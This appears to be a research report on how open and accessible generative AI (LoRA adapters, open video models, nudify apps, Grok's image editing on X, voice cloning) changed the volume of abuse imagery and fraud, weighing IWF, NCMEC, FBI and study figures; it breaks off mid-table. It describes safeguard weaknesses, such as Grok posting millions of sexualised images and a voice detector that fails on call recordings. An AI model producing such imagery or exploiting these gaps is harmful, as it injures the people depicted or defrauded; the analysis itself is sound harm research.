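The technique that spread most widely is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning with many legitimate uses, such as teaching a model an artist's own style. A layer of a neural network is essentially a large table of numbers, W. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in the table. LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction, which is the product of two much thinner tables, B and A. The adapted layer then uses

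W + BA

If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers. If B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, the correction takes only 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Training the correction takes much less memory and time, and produces a small file that anyone with the same base model can add to their copy.

Small add-on files called LoRAs let people adapt an existing image model to produce abuse imagery, without needing a better base model. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) concludes that LoRA has moved the "means of production" of AI abuse imagery from technical specialists to ordinary users. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 LoRAs on one dark-web forum, some of them imitating known victims. The files work offline, so people can keep using their copies after a website removes them.

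Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) measured the public part of this trade in *Deepfakes on Demand*. They searched Civitai, a site where people share image models, for variants tagged "Celebrity", a label used almost exclusively for models that imitate identifiable people. They found 34,439 variants, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. They also examined about 2,000 deepfake variants more closely, on Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face, and found that 96% targeted women. Some targets were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

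Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded those 34,439 variants, and one account had uploaded 975 of them. The variants averaged about 5,300 downloads per uploader. Cheap fine-tuning therefore widened access by letting more people make variants and far more people use them without training anything.

The base models behind this growth were often old. Meyer (2022) reported that Stability AI had released version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, which made noticeably better pictures, barely three months after the original. Yet more than two years later, when Hawkins and colleagues did their study, people were still downloading version 1.5 from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month. Stability AI could not withdraw its earlier models after releasing better ones.

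A better base model later added to the growth. In August 2024 Black Forest Labs released Flux, a higher-quality open image model, and uploads of new celebrity variants to Civitai jumped that month. By December 2024, users were uploading almost 2,400 a month. Of the Flux variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined on the two sites, 29% imitated identifiable people, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants. They attribute the jump both to Flux's better pictures and to an architecture that took fewer resources to customise, but their data don't show how much each contributed.

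The counts also don't measure abuse directly. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity variants "sexy" but only 0.1% "nsfw" (not safe for work, meaning sexually explicit). Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to label their variants vaguely. One download can lead to no images or to thousands, and some of the growth must reflect a new website gaining users. The study is better evidence that the tools spread than of how much harm people did with them.

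### Abuse videos replaced stills in 2025

In 2025 several developers published the weights of capable video generators. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identified 3,443 AI-generated child sexual abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). The total number of AI-generated abuse images and videos it identified rose by only 14%, to 8,029.

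The two figures are compatible because the number of stills fell. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a combined total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025. Subtracting the 8,029 from 2025 leaves 7,007 for 2024, of which 6,994 were stills. The 2025 total included 4,586 stills, about a third fewer than in 2024.

| AI-generated material the IWF found | 2024 | 2025 |
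|---|---|---|
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| Total images and videos | 7,007 | 8,029 |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 |

IWF analysts say people who used to make still images appear to have switched to video, although the charity does not record this. On these figures, a new capability changed the form of the material much more than the amount found.

AI video generation may also have made the material more severe. British law sorts child sexual abuse images into three categories, and 65% of the AI videos fell into the most severe, Category A, compared with 43% of non-AI videos. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts the Category A share of AI stills from 2025 at 23%.

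But the IWF's two-year figures suggest that AI stills were much more severe in 2024 than in 2025. Across both years, 33% of AI stills were in Category A. If the share was 23% in 2025, it must have been about 40% in 2024. With videos included, Category A made up about 40% of all AI material in 2024 and 41% in 2025. The most severe material had mostly moved from stills to video. This estimate is rough, because the IWF page with the 33% figure also gives percentages for non-AI material that conflict with the charity's other releases. The legal category also doesn't account for length, realism or sound, all of which increased.

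All of these numbers depend on where analysts look. The IWF lists tips from the public and its own choice of search locations among the influences on its video count, alongside the new open models. Its analysts cannot go behind paywalls or into encrypted spaces, according to Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026), so the charity considers its finds "a partial view" of a total that is probably much larger. If analysts spent more time in 2025 on forums that favoured video, the count would show more videos and fewer stills even if nobody had changed what they made.

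The number of reports rose from 193 to 491, proportionally far more than the number of images and videos. The average report contained about 36 AI images or videos in 2024 and about 16 in 2025. Either the material had spread to more places in smaller amounts, or analysts had found more of the places where it already was. Both would increase the number of reports without a similar rise in production.

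Half-year figures help date the increase. The Japan Times (2025) reported 210 webpages with AI material in the first half of 2025, up from 42 a year earlier, and 1,286 videos, up from two. If the IWF counts each webpage as one report, subtracting the webpage figures from the annual totals gives the counts for the other half-years.

| Half-year | Reports | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 42 | 2 |
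| July to December 2024 | 151 | 11 |
| January to June 2025 | 210 | 1,286 |
| July to December 2025 | 281 | 2,157 |

Reports more than tripled during 2024, before abuse videos appeared in significant numbers, so open video models cannot explain the start of that rise. The timing of these models does, however, closely match that of the videos.

The fall in stills was reversed in 2026. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reported that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI stills in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025. At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about 12,600, 80% more than in 2024. The new figures do not include videos. They make it harder to argue that new technology changes only the form of this material, because the amount found also rose sharply a year later. They depend just as much as the earlier figures on where analysts searched.

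Reports from victims avoid that problem. British children can use a service called Report Remove to have sexual images of themselves blocked. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026), 420 reports in the first half of 2026 involved images that the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, so the rate roughly doubled. The count includes fakes made with ordinary editing software, and it would also rise if more children heard about the service, but it supports the view that the increase in 2026 is real.

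### What inflated the CyberTipline figures

The increase looks much larger in the American data. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline, which collects reports of suspected child exploitation from the public and online companies. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

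Amazon's AI division filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. These came from scanning its training data for files that matched a database of known abuse pictures, not from people generating images. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn traced the confusion to a checkbox labelled "Generative AI" on the reporting form. Companies ticked it when a user had made an image or typed a request for one, but also when old material turned up in training data. Of the 485,000 reports with the box ticked in the first half of 2025, Amazon filed 380,000, and by its own account none of those involved AI-generated material.

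Many of Amazon's reports may not have involved abuse images. A spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) said the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced a high percentage of false positives. For about six months, journalists and politicians had cited the reports as evidence of a flood of AI-made imagery.

Without Amazon, the increase is smaller but still large. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports of people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI abuse material. That total appears to consist of about 145,000 reports of users altering existing abuse files with AI, 30,000 of users trying to generate material from an uploaded file and a written request, and 7,000 of users who had generated or possessed such material. Another 133,000 reports mentioned AI without enough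 detail to classify them.

The earlier figures need the same correction. Kamachee and colleagues cite the rise from 4,700 to 67,000 reports as evidence of a surge after Stable Diffusion, but Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of those were marked as AI-related, about 36,000 came from everyone else. The comparable figure for 2025 is between 330,000 and 400,000, about a tenfold rise. Nobody can tell from the totals how much of that rise is new abuse and how much is companies looking harder.

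Even fully completed CyberTipline reports would reveal little about open models, because a company can report only what passes through its own systems. OpenAI, which monitors requests to its models, filed 75,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025. When someone runs an open image generator at home, nothing is reported unless they later upload or send the result through a service that checks for such material. The CyberTipline therefore misses most successful attempts on private computers, though it records many failed attempts on closed services.

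The most reliable count comes from NCMEC's staff, who labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025. The companies that submitted files had flagged only about 11,000. The staff's total is still a small part of what the tipline handles, since it received 61.8 million files in 2025 alone. The IWF found similarly low proportions that year. AI accounted for 1% of the abuse stills it acted on and, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, for 3,443 of 63,682 criminal videos, or about 5%.

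### Were open video models a new capability?

Companies that kept their model weights private were the first to show convincing video. OpenAI presented Sora in 2024, and by 2025 Google and Runway also had generators that could approach broadcast quality. The IWF found just 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024, and the number surged when developers published the weights of capable models. If the task is making realistic video from a description, the capability jump happened on company servers and 2025 was a jump in access, a sequence similar to that of 2022.

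The answer is less clear if the task is making realistic sexual video. Closed products had filters to prevent this, so an open model may have been the first system to do it well. Several open video models had appeared by the end of 2024, but few abuse videos had turned up, so open weights were not enough by themselves. People who already used open image generators needed a video model that worked, rather than access to a new kind of tool. In the harm formula, better open models raised the success rate, s, for a large number of existing users, N.

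The rise in abuse videos is best explained by capability and access together. Strong closed models did not produce a wave of such videos, and neither did weak open ones. The rise came with models that were both strong and open, as expected if harm depends on capability multiplied by access. A safety test of Sora, a closed model, would have caught little of this, but a check on a capable open model before its release could have caught it.

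Kamachee and colleagues found that much of the activity involved a handful of models. They searched Civitai and a site that archives its content for ten popular families of open video models. One family accounted for 62% of the results for adult models and 41% of the results for other models. They used adult content in general as a proxy for non-consensual images, which are hard to count. The same family accounted for 94% of the adult videos on Civitai and 91% of the other videos, so its dominance may owe as much to its popularity as to its suitability for abuse.

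Skill still matters. The IWF's analysts say that many of the AI images and videos they see come from people using powerful hardware and methods that can take months to master. Euronews describes a few well-known creators with advanced skills who make the longer and more sophisticated videos. If a small group made most of the 3,443 videos, the rise reflects committed users' greater abilities more than an increase in the number of users. The IWF counts files and webpages and has no figure for how many people made them.

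## Undressing tools, from niche sites to Grok on X

Making long AI abuse videos may take months of practice, but using an undressing tool, also called a nudify app, takes almost none. The user uploads an ordinary photograph, and the software returns a fake sexual image. Such tools had existed for more than six years by New Year 2026, when users of the social network X got its built-in chatbot, Grok, to make millions of sexualised pictures in under two weeks. Several groups counted those pictures, and X then restricted the feature, so the episode shows what happened both when access widened and when it narrowed.

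### From DeepNude to a paid industry

In December 2017, members of a Reddit forum were putting the faces of famous women onto the bodies of pornographic performers. Reddit banned the forum two months later, and many members moved to a new website, MrDeepFakes. Face-swapping took skill, but in 2019 an app called DeepNude automated a simpler task, turning a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that the app had over 95,000 active users and could not produce images of men, because it was trained only on pictures of women. DeepNude shut down in June 2019 after a public outcry.

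The year 2019 is a reasonable date for the capability jump, since even a crude fake can humiliate someone. Ding and colleagues note that the early images were less realistic but still did serious harm. A stricter threshold, such as the ability to make a convincing picture of anybody from a single snapshot, would move the jump to 2022 or 2023. Both dates are well before the Grok episode.

For years, making a good fake took a lot of work. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) found about 43,000 sexual videos of some 3,800 people in the site's public data from late 2023, five years after it opened. The videos had more than 1.5 billion views, but only 1,880 users had posted them. Makers needed plenty of pictures of the target's face, skill with the software and a powerful computer. People without these could commission a video, at an average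 price of $87.50 in the 58 posts that gave a price. The site closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off.

Meanwhile, the trade had moved from custom work on forums to automated websites, as Lakatos describes in *A Revealing Picture*, a report for the research company Graphika. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) puts the decisive change in 2023, when general-purpose image models let anyone make a fake nude of any woman from one photo, with no technical skill. That year, girls in at least nine countries discovered that male classmates had done this to them. The timing fits the release of Stable Diffusion's weights in August 2022, but undressing sites do not disclose which models they run, according to Ding and colleagues, so the connection is plausible but undocumented. The pictures also became more realistic as the tools became easier to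 use, so we cannot tell from the 2023 wave how much each change contributed.

By 2026 most undressing sites offered a few free pictures, then charged as little as $1 per picture, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Bots on the messaging app Telegram sold similar images in chats. The best traffic figures come from four separate counts, including one reported in 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*.

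| Source | Period | Sites counted | Traffic per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakatos | September 2023 | 34 | Over 24 million unique visitors |
| 404 Media | 2025 | 31 | 21 million visits |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 10 | Over 10 million visits |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | Early 2026 | 181 | Over 40 million unique visitors |

These figures do not form a trend, because one visitor can make many visits and the 181 sites include face-swapping tools and general picture editors with weak safeguards. The only like-for-like comparison is Indicator's, which found that traffic to its ten sites had grown by 4% in six months. Undressing tools therefore had a very large but slowly growing audience just before the Grok episode.

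Victim counts vary even more than traffic counts. In a survey by Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said that someone had targeted them with deepfake nudes. Indicator's *Synthetic non consensual intimate imagery* puts this at about a million teenagers. UNICEF estimates that up to 1.2 million children in 11 countries have been victims of sexual deepfakes, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*. By contrast, Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 tally of about 600 affected students worldwide, in nearly 90 schools. Survey results depend on what teenagers know and how they understand the question, but even if the surveys are far off, most cases would still be missing from any list of known incidents.

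### From the editing feature to the restrictions

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, develops Grok and owns X, where Grok has its own account. Anyone could tag that account in a reply to another person's photo and ask for a change. Grok then posted the altered picture as a public reply under the original post, where the person in the photo and all of their followers could see it.

X users were already asking Grok to undress people in photos before the surge. In August 2025, xAI introduced a mode for adult content on Grok's own website. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a briefing from a European nonprofit, describes how undressing requests on X escalated throughout December. On 28 December, Grok's account posted a generated apology for sexualised images of two young girls. On 29 December, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X gave users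 a feature for altering real photos.

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, written for The New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from a company that collects posts on X to count the images Grok's account posted before and after. The account posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before Musk's posts, and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, from 31 December to 8 January.

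In a ten-minute period on 2 January, Reuters counted 102 requests to put people in bikinis, DW reported. Musk wrote the next day that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On 6 January, X's head of product announced record engagement without mentioning the images. On 7 January, the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a nonprofit, collected 1,625 requests in one hour. According to CIR's *Grok'd*, 72% of the requests concerned images of women, and 98% of those were sexualised. More than half of all the requests used similar or repeated wording, which suggests that people copied others' requests. CIR searched by keyword, so its percentages describe abusive requests, not everything people asked of Grok.

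X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users on 8 January, or 9 January according to European reports. The following week it announced that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing.

### Why the two estimates differ

Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images posted from 1 to 7 January, one to detect women and the other to classify whether each image was sexual. The reporters then checked a selection by eye.

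The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from 29 December to 8 January. It analysed them with automated tools and manual review, according to Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images*. It found 12,995 sexualised images, or 65% of the sample, according to results reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to the total of 4.6 million images gives about 3 million sexualised images. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

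The estimates differ mostly because they cover different things. The New York Times counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure. CCDH counted men, women and children, and its definition covered anyone in underwear or swimwear, in a sexual position, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. CCDH's period was also two days longer, but those days added only about 200,000 images. Even if all were sexualised, they would explain only about a sixth of the 1.2 million gap.

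The 65% figure has a sampling error of less than one percentage point. Sampling error matters more for the estimated number of images of children, which is based on only 101 images. The usual margin of error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes in judging age from a picture.

Neither figure measures consent. SpaceDaily pointed out that CCDH did not report how many of the people shown had agreed to the images. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* noted that adult performers, hoping to benefit from the attention, were asking Grok to undress their own pictures, and that they made up a sizeable part of the visible feed. Other evidence suggests that most requests involved somebody else. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok's account were replies, and that 97.5% of those were under another user's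 post. These percentages include ordinary questions to Grok as well as image requests.

The number of sexualised images rose under either estimate. Even if all 311,762 earlier images had been sexualised, the lower estimate for the next nine days would be almost six times as high.

### Was Grok bigger than the undressing sites?

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour from Grok's account on 5–6 January. The other five leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The 79 could be the average for each site or the total for all five, so Grok's output was either about 17 times or about 85 times the five sites' combined output.

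Grok clearly led in public images but may not have made the most images overall, since Oh could count only visible images and undressing sites can deliver theirs privately. The ten sites in Indicator's October count received about 3 million visits in an average nine-day period. If half of those visits produced one picture each, the sites would have made about 1.5 million pictures, not far below the New York Times estimate for Grok. Nobody has published the share of visits that end in a picture.

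Conger and colleagues also compare Grok with MrDeepFakes, which accumulated 43,000 videos in five years. Even the lower estimate for Grok is about 40 times that number, and it covers only nine days. These totals are a poor guide to relative harm, because an explicit video took far more work than a still of someone in a bikini and may do more damage. The number of people creating or posting the material is a better comparison. Bouchaud's sample of 20,000 Grok images came from 8,500 users, more than four times as many as had posted all the videos on MrDeepFakes.

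### What happened when X cut back

In AI Forensics' sample from 25 December to 1 January, 53% of Grok's images showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10%. Grok could still make such images, and more explicit ones, in its own app and on its website, so the fall on X is strong evidence that access drove the number of such images there.

X's two restrictions affected different parts of the harm formula. The payment rule reduced N, the number of people who could use the tool. Verified users made 22% of the images before the rule and virtually all of them afterwards, according to AI Forensics, and Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. The filter reduced u, the share of attempts that are not blocked. A payment rule alone should not change what the average picture shows, unless paying users request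 different images, so the fall from 53% to under 10% probably came from the filter. *Grok chatbot hosted on X platform said to be rejecting deepfake requests* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026) supports this interpretation. It reported on 14 January that Grok's account had stopped fulfilling such requests from both free and paying users.

A rough calculation shows how the two would combine. If verified users had kept making images at their old rate and nobody else had subscribed, 22% of the images would have remained. If the share showing minimal attire had then fallen from 53% to 10%, the number of minimal-attire images would have dropped to about 4% of its original level. Some people surely did subscribe, and no count of images from late January has been published to check the result against.

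Part of the fall may have come from users moving to other ways of reaching Grok. Ding and colleagues explain that one model can be available through several interfaces, and free users could still reach Grok's image tools through its app, its website and other parts of X. The website required no login when CIR tried it. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The total effect of the restrictions is unknown without figures for how much people used the app and website before and after they took effect.

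The public decline lasted. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* summarised a WIRED investigation. Researchers told the magazine that the filters appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people, and such images had become noticeably rarer on X. Users on Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter rules.

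### Six changes at once

The Grok episode combined a low price, one-step use, a huge audience, promotion by X's owner, weak safeguards and perhaps better image editing. The data can separate the effects of some of these factors.

Promotion has the strongest link to the rise, because volume jumped after Musk's posts. But the editing feature arrived only two days earlier and may also have had a large effect. CCDH's count, which starts on 29 December, is about 200,000 images higher than the New York Times count, which starts on 31 December. If both are right, Grok's account posted about 100,000 images a day on 29 and 30 December, compared with about 16,000 a day in the previous week and 490,000 a day afterwards. Daily volume would then have risen about sixfold when the feature arrived and about fivefold again after Musk's posts. This estimate is uncertain because the totals are rounded and come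 from different organisations. The feature would also have kept spreading without Musk's posts.

Price does not explain the rise, because Grok was free before and after 31 December. It may explain part of the later fall, but the payment rule also made abuse less anonymous because, as CIR points out, a subscription links an account to billing details.

The effect of the public format is harder to assess. Grok's replies were already public before the rise, so the format alone cannot explain why the rise began when it did. It probably made the rise larger, since each picture also showed onlookers what to ask for. A fake posted under a woman's own photo, where her friends and colleagues can see it, also harms her differently from one that a stranger keeps on a phone. A comparison with private use of Grok's app could show how much the audience mattered, but xAI has not published one.

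January's fall is the clearest evidence of the safeguards' effect, because X kept the public format and changed what Grok's account would produce. Comparisons with other companies are weaker evidence, because their products' pictures do not automatically appear on a social network. WIRED found that people had used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to put women in bikinis, so those products had at least some of the same ability. CIR observes that such rivals, with basic safeguards, were "far less visibly abused at scale". It is uncertain whether xAI weakened its safeguards before the surge. According to Indicator, CNN reported that shortly before the surge, Musk had complained in a meeting about restrictions on Grok's images and videos.

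Better editing is the only one of the six that would count as a new capability, and there is little evidence for it. No published account dates a new Grok image model to the last days of December. Dedicated sites could already do more than Grok. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* reports that by mid-2025 a growing number of them could turn one photo into an explicit image or a short video. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that Grok typically refused to generate nudity but complied with requests for revealing clothes. Good editing may still have helped the trend grow, because people are less likely to copy a trend whose results look bad, but the available figures cannot measure that effect.

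## Voice cloning, from research code to phone fraud

Nobody has measured how much improvements in image editing contributed to the Grok surge. Voice cloning is better documented, because speech researchers routinely ask listeners to rate how closely a copied voice matches the real one. Those ratings go back to 2018, so they give some idea of how good the copies were each time access widened.

### From hours of recordings to a few seconds

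Copying a voice used to take hours of recorded speech. In February 2018, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu did it with a few short samples. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes two methods. One fine-tuned a speech model on the new voice, and the other trained a separate network to describe the voice directly. The second method needed much less time and memory, but its speech sounded slightly less natural.

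Google used the second method that June. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of three connected networks, none of which needs retraining for a new speaker. The first converts a few seconds of speech into 256 numbers that characterise the speaker. The second combines those numbers with a written sentence to produce a spectrogram, a chart of the frequencies present at each moment. The third turns the spectrogram into sound.

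The copies were recognisable but imperfect. On a similarity scale from 1 to 5, listeners gave them 3.03, compared with 4.33 for two real recordings of the same person and 1.83 for recordings of two different people of the same gender. Jia and colleagues warned that people could use the technology for impersonation, and confirmed that software could easily tell the copies from real speech.

In June 2019, a developer published free code for Google's method of cloning a voice from five seconds of audio, according to Synced's *Clone a Voice in Five Seconds With This AI Toolbox* (2019). The free code probably made worse copies than Google's own system. Google had trained the first network on private recordings of 18,000 people using voice search. When Jia and colleagues replaced these with public recordings of about 8,400 people, the similarity score fell from 3.03 to 2.54.

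The first reported fraud came slightly before the public code. In March 2019, the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a fraudster after a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. In early 2020, a manager in Hong Kong began authorising transfers totalling $35 million after a similar call. The evidence that the voices were cloned is the judgement of an insurer in the first case and of investigators in the second, and a good human mimic could have made either call. If the voices were cloned, a few capable criminals were using the technology years before it was easy to get.

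### One withheld system and one open one

On 5 January 2023, Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, which could copy a voice from three seconds of audio (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*). Software cuts the audio into 75 slices a second and represents each slice with eight codes. VALL-E takes the codes for the sample and the sounds of a new sentence, then predicts the codes for that speaker saying the sentence, much as a chatbot predicts text. The researchers trained it on 60,000 hours of English speech, at least a hundred times as much as earlier systems had used.

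Wang and colleagues mentioned the risk of impersonation, and Microsoft released no code, as noted in AI Business' *Microsoft’s VALL-E Generates Speech From Just 3 Seconds of Audio*.

ElevenLabs, a British startup, opened a test version of its own system to the public on 23 January, according to Gizmodo's *AI Voice Simulator Easily Abused to Deepfake Celebrities Spouting Racism and Homophobia*. Users could sign up quickly and clone a voice from a clean recording of just over a minute. On 29 January, 4chan users posted clips of celebrities' voices making racist and violent remarks, Vice reported. The next day ElevenLabs acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases". It didn't identify the cases, but one 4chan post with a wide selection of the clips linked to its product. The AI Incident Database records the whole episode as a single entry, *Incident 508*.

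Microsoft demonstrated voice cloning with VALL-E, and 18 days later a company with far less money put a similar system on the web. People were abusing the second system within a week. Nobody abused VALL-E, although it needed about a twentieth as much audio and was more capable by that measure. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the public had no access to VALL-E and could not have abused it however capable it was.

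The free code of 2019 is a more useful comparison. It was public and needed less audio than ElevenLabs did, yet three and a half years later Vice still described the spread of fake audio as "only just beginning". Public access to the method had not been enough to make fake audio widespread. ElevenLabs had a website that required no programming, and its voices sounded much better.

### How good the copies were

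Researchers at Google and Microsoft both tested voice similarity on speakers from the same collection of audiobook recordings. Because the two studies used different listeners, the gap between real and copied speech within each study is more informative than the raw scores. Microsoft's researchers also tested YourTTS, a published model that they considered the best available for copying unfamiliar voices.

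| System | Public? | Real recordings | Copies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's system, 2018 | No | 4.33 | 3.03 | 1.30 |
| YourTTS, as tested by Microsoft | Yes | 4.50 | 3.45 | 1.05 |
| VALL-E, January 2023 | No | 4.50 | 4.38 | 0.12 |

At the start of 2023, the best published model was only a little closer to a real voice than Google's had been in 2018. If ElevenLabs's copies were nearly as good as VALL-E's, its launch gave the public convincing copies for the first time, and the quality of public tools jumped on the same day that access widened. Gizmodo wrote that a layperson might not be able to tell a fake clip of the podcaster Joe Rogan from a real one, although longer clips sounded robotic.

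The table probably makes VALL-E look better than it was. Microsoft used only six listeners for the similarity scores and one sentence from each of 40 speakers. On a second set of recordings, with a wider range of accents, VALL-E scored 3.81 and YourTTS 3.70, against 4.29 for real speech. YourTTS had an advantage because it had trained on most of those speakers. Even so, VALL-E clearly imitated some voices much better than others.

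By 2025 listeners also struggled to tell commercial voice clones from real voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that people judged a clone and the original voice to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a cloned voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

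Better quality therefore probably explains part of the 2023 abuse, since a celebrity prank depends on people recognising the voice. The case is weaker for phone fraud, because a phone line hides many flaws and a parent who has just heard that a child is in trouble listens less critically than a volunteer in a laboratory. A copy that scored 3 out of 5 in 2018 might have been good enough for some calls. If so, the necessary capability arrived years before ElevenLabs, and the later change was mostly in who could make the calls.

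### ElevenLabs' restrictions and the Biden robocall

When the abuse began, ElevenLabs could already trace any clip to the account that made it. It said it was considering further safeguards, including payment details, full identity checks and manual approval of every cloning request. Some 4chan users said the company had banned them, according to AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023). By January 2024, ElevenLabs required users to pay by credit card to clone a voice.

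A card requirement should deter pranksters more than thieves. It ends free, anonymous use, but a small fee is unlikely to stop someone who hopes to steal thousands of dollars. ElevenLabs has not published misuse figures from before and after the change, so the effect of the requirement is unknown.

Just before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. It was the best-known political fake of that winter. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs*, describe how investigators traced the audio. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, removed the noise and silence from a recording and cut it into 155 quarter-second pieces. It compared them with samples from more than 100 speech systems and concluded that the voice almost certainly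 came from ElevenLabs. According to a person familiar with the matter, ElevenLabs then traced the clip to its creator and suspended the account.

Tracing worked, but only after the calls had gone out. They probably had little effect on voters, as with most political fakes, but they inadvertently tested another safeguard, ElevenLabs' public detector, which was supposed to recognise the company's own audio. When Bloomberg's reporters gave it a recording of the robocall, it showed a 2% chance that the voice was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. For Pindrop's cleaned copy, the figure was 84%. A moderator on the company's support forum had explained that the detector needed the original file. Someone who receives a fraudulent call never has that file, so the detector offers almost no protection against phone fraud.

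The scale of the service made human review difficult. ElevenLabs' chief executive said that 99% of the uses the company saw were positive and that five of its 40 staff worked on moderation. The company had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous 12 months, so if 1% of that was harmful, moderators would have had more than a year of harmful audio to find.

In 2025, Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six commercial voice-cloning products. Four, including ElevenLabs', had no technical way to check that the speaker had agreed to the cloning. Users could tick a box to confirm that they had the right to copy a voice. This suggests that, two years after the 4chan episode, the main safeguards still identified the customer rather than protecting the person whose voice was copied.

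### Models that companies held back

Other companies kept similar technology to themselves for longer. OpenAI first developed Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from 15 seconds of audio, in late 2022, before either VALL-E or ElevenLabs' launch. It announced the tool in March 2024 and gave access to only a small group of partners. Three months later, Microsoft's *VALL-E 2* (2024) reported that a new version had reached "human parity" on both test sets used for its predecessor. Microsoft said the model was purely a research project and that it had no plans to open it to the public, a decision that Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* attributed to the risk of misuse.

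By then these decisions could do little to limit total abuse, because anyone with a credit card had been able to buy a convincing clone for more than a year. Holding back Voice Engine may have kept OpenAI's customers from misusing it, but a fraudster could go to a competitor.

Open weights then also removed the need for a credit card. In August 2025, Microsoft published a speech model, VibeVoice, that could imitate a voice from a sample. The company disabled the project's code page the next month, after finding that people were using the model in ways it had not intended. People who had already downloaded the files could keep using them, out of reach of the tracing and bans that had worked in the robocall case.

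### What the FBI's fraud figures contain

The people who made the 4chan clips posted them in public, so the start of that abuse is easy to date. Fraud is harder to track because victims may never learn that a voice was fake, and many don't report their losses.

The main American source is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The FBI did not track AI as a category in 2023 or 2024, so these figures cannot show a trend.

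The FBI gives no total for cloned voices. It describes faked voices in four types of crime, and the table shows all AI-related losses for each type, whether or not a faked voice was involved.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Losses | How criminals use faked voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | False endorsements by celebrities and executives |
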